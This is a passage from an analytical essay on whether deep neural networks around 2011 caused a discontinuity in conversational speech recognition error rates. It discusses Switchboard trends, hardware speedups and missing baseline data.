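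The average includes a period with little progress. If the 2004 system would have scored 11% to 12.5% on SWB, networks did not clearly pass it until 2013 or 2014. From 2014 to 2017 the best error rate on SWB fell from 10.4% to 5.1%, or 21% a year. The best systems therefore began to improve faster, rather than making a single jump, and this happened two or three years after the Microsoft result. The 2011 network began the work that led to this faster progress, but at first its main effect was to let a simple recogniser come close to the accuracy of an elaborate one.

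In 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM forecast from "historical trends" that speech recognition would reach human accuracy within a decade. Going from their own 8.0% error rate to the roughly 4% they assumed for humans in ten years takes a relative reduction of only 7% a year, so even then they did not assume that the new pace would last.

Constantin also questions whether the jump went beyond what additional processing power would have produced anyway. In the voice-search experiment, training was about 30 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary one. At that ratio, the 20 to 30 days of training for the Switchboard network would have taken roughly 1.6 to 2.5 years on an ordinary processor. If processors double in speed every two years, a 30-fold speedup takes about ten years. Some of the abruptness therefore came from a sudden change in usable hardware.

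Computing power alone was not enough. Adding more Gaussians had stopped improving Microsoft's mixture models, so faster hardware would have done little for them, whereas extra computation could make the network more accurate.

### What the record cannot show

There is no series of official results for the best Gaussian systems between NIST's last telephone test, in 2004, and the Microsoft experiment. AI Impacts' method excludes an apparent jump when earlier data are probably missing, because missing data can make gradual progress look sudden. Its rules, applied strictly, might therefore leave the 2011 result unclassified.

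Opinions from the time are a poor substitute for the missing tests. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of how fast algorithms improve, cites a 2012 claim by the speech researcher Roger Moore that error rates on conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20% to 50%. But on the SWB calls, Cambridge had gone below 20% in 2000, and the Microsoft network did so in 2011. Moore's claim may have been more accurate for harder recordings, such as meetings, or for recognisers that did not adapt to the speaker.

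It is also unclear how much further Gaussian systems could have improved. If the best systems had kept reducing their error rate by 10% a year after 2004, they would have reached 7.7% on the 2003 test by 2011, compared with about 23% for the unadapted network. That pace was unlikely without another large collection of speech. Grace cites two studies of broadcast news in which multiplying the training data by a given factor lowered the error rate by a constant number of percentage points. Moore extrapolated results of this kind in 2003 and estimated that a recogniser would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech to make no errors. These results suggest that more data alone would have brought slow progress, but they do not rule out faster progress from better methods.

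Published results after 2004 also differ from official ones in that researchers chose when to report and which calls to use, and could test repeatedly on SWB while developing their systems. Differences between laboratories add uncertainty. The adapted mixtures of 2011 and 2013 were trained on about the same 300 hours of Switchboard speech, yet their error rates were 20.4% and 18.6%. An improvement of that size would have taken a year and a half at the pace of 2000 to 2004.

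Two missing error rates would settle much of the argument about the best systems. The first, for IBM's 2004 recogniser on the SWB calls, can only be estimated for now. The second is the rate a leading group could have reached in 2011 with a Gaussian system built for an official evaluation, using all the available speech, several passes and the discriminative methods developed since 2004.
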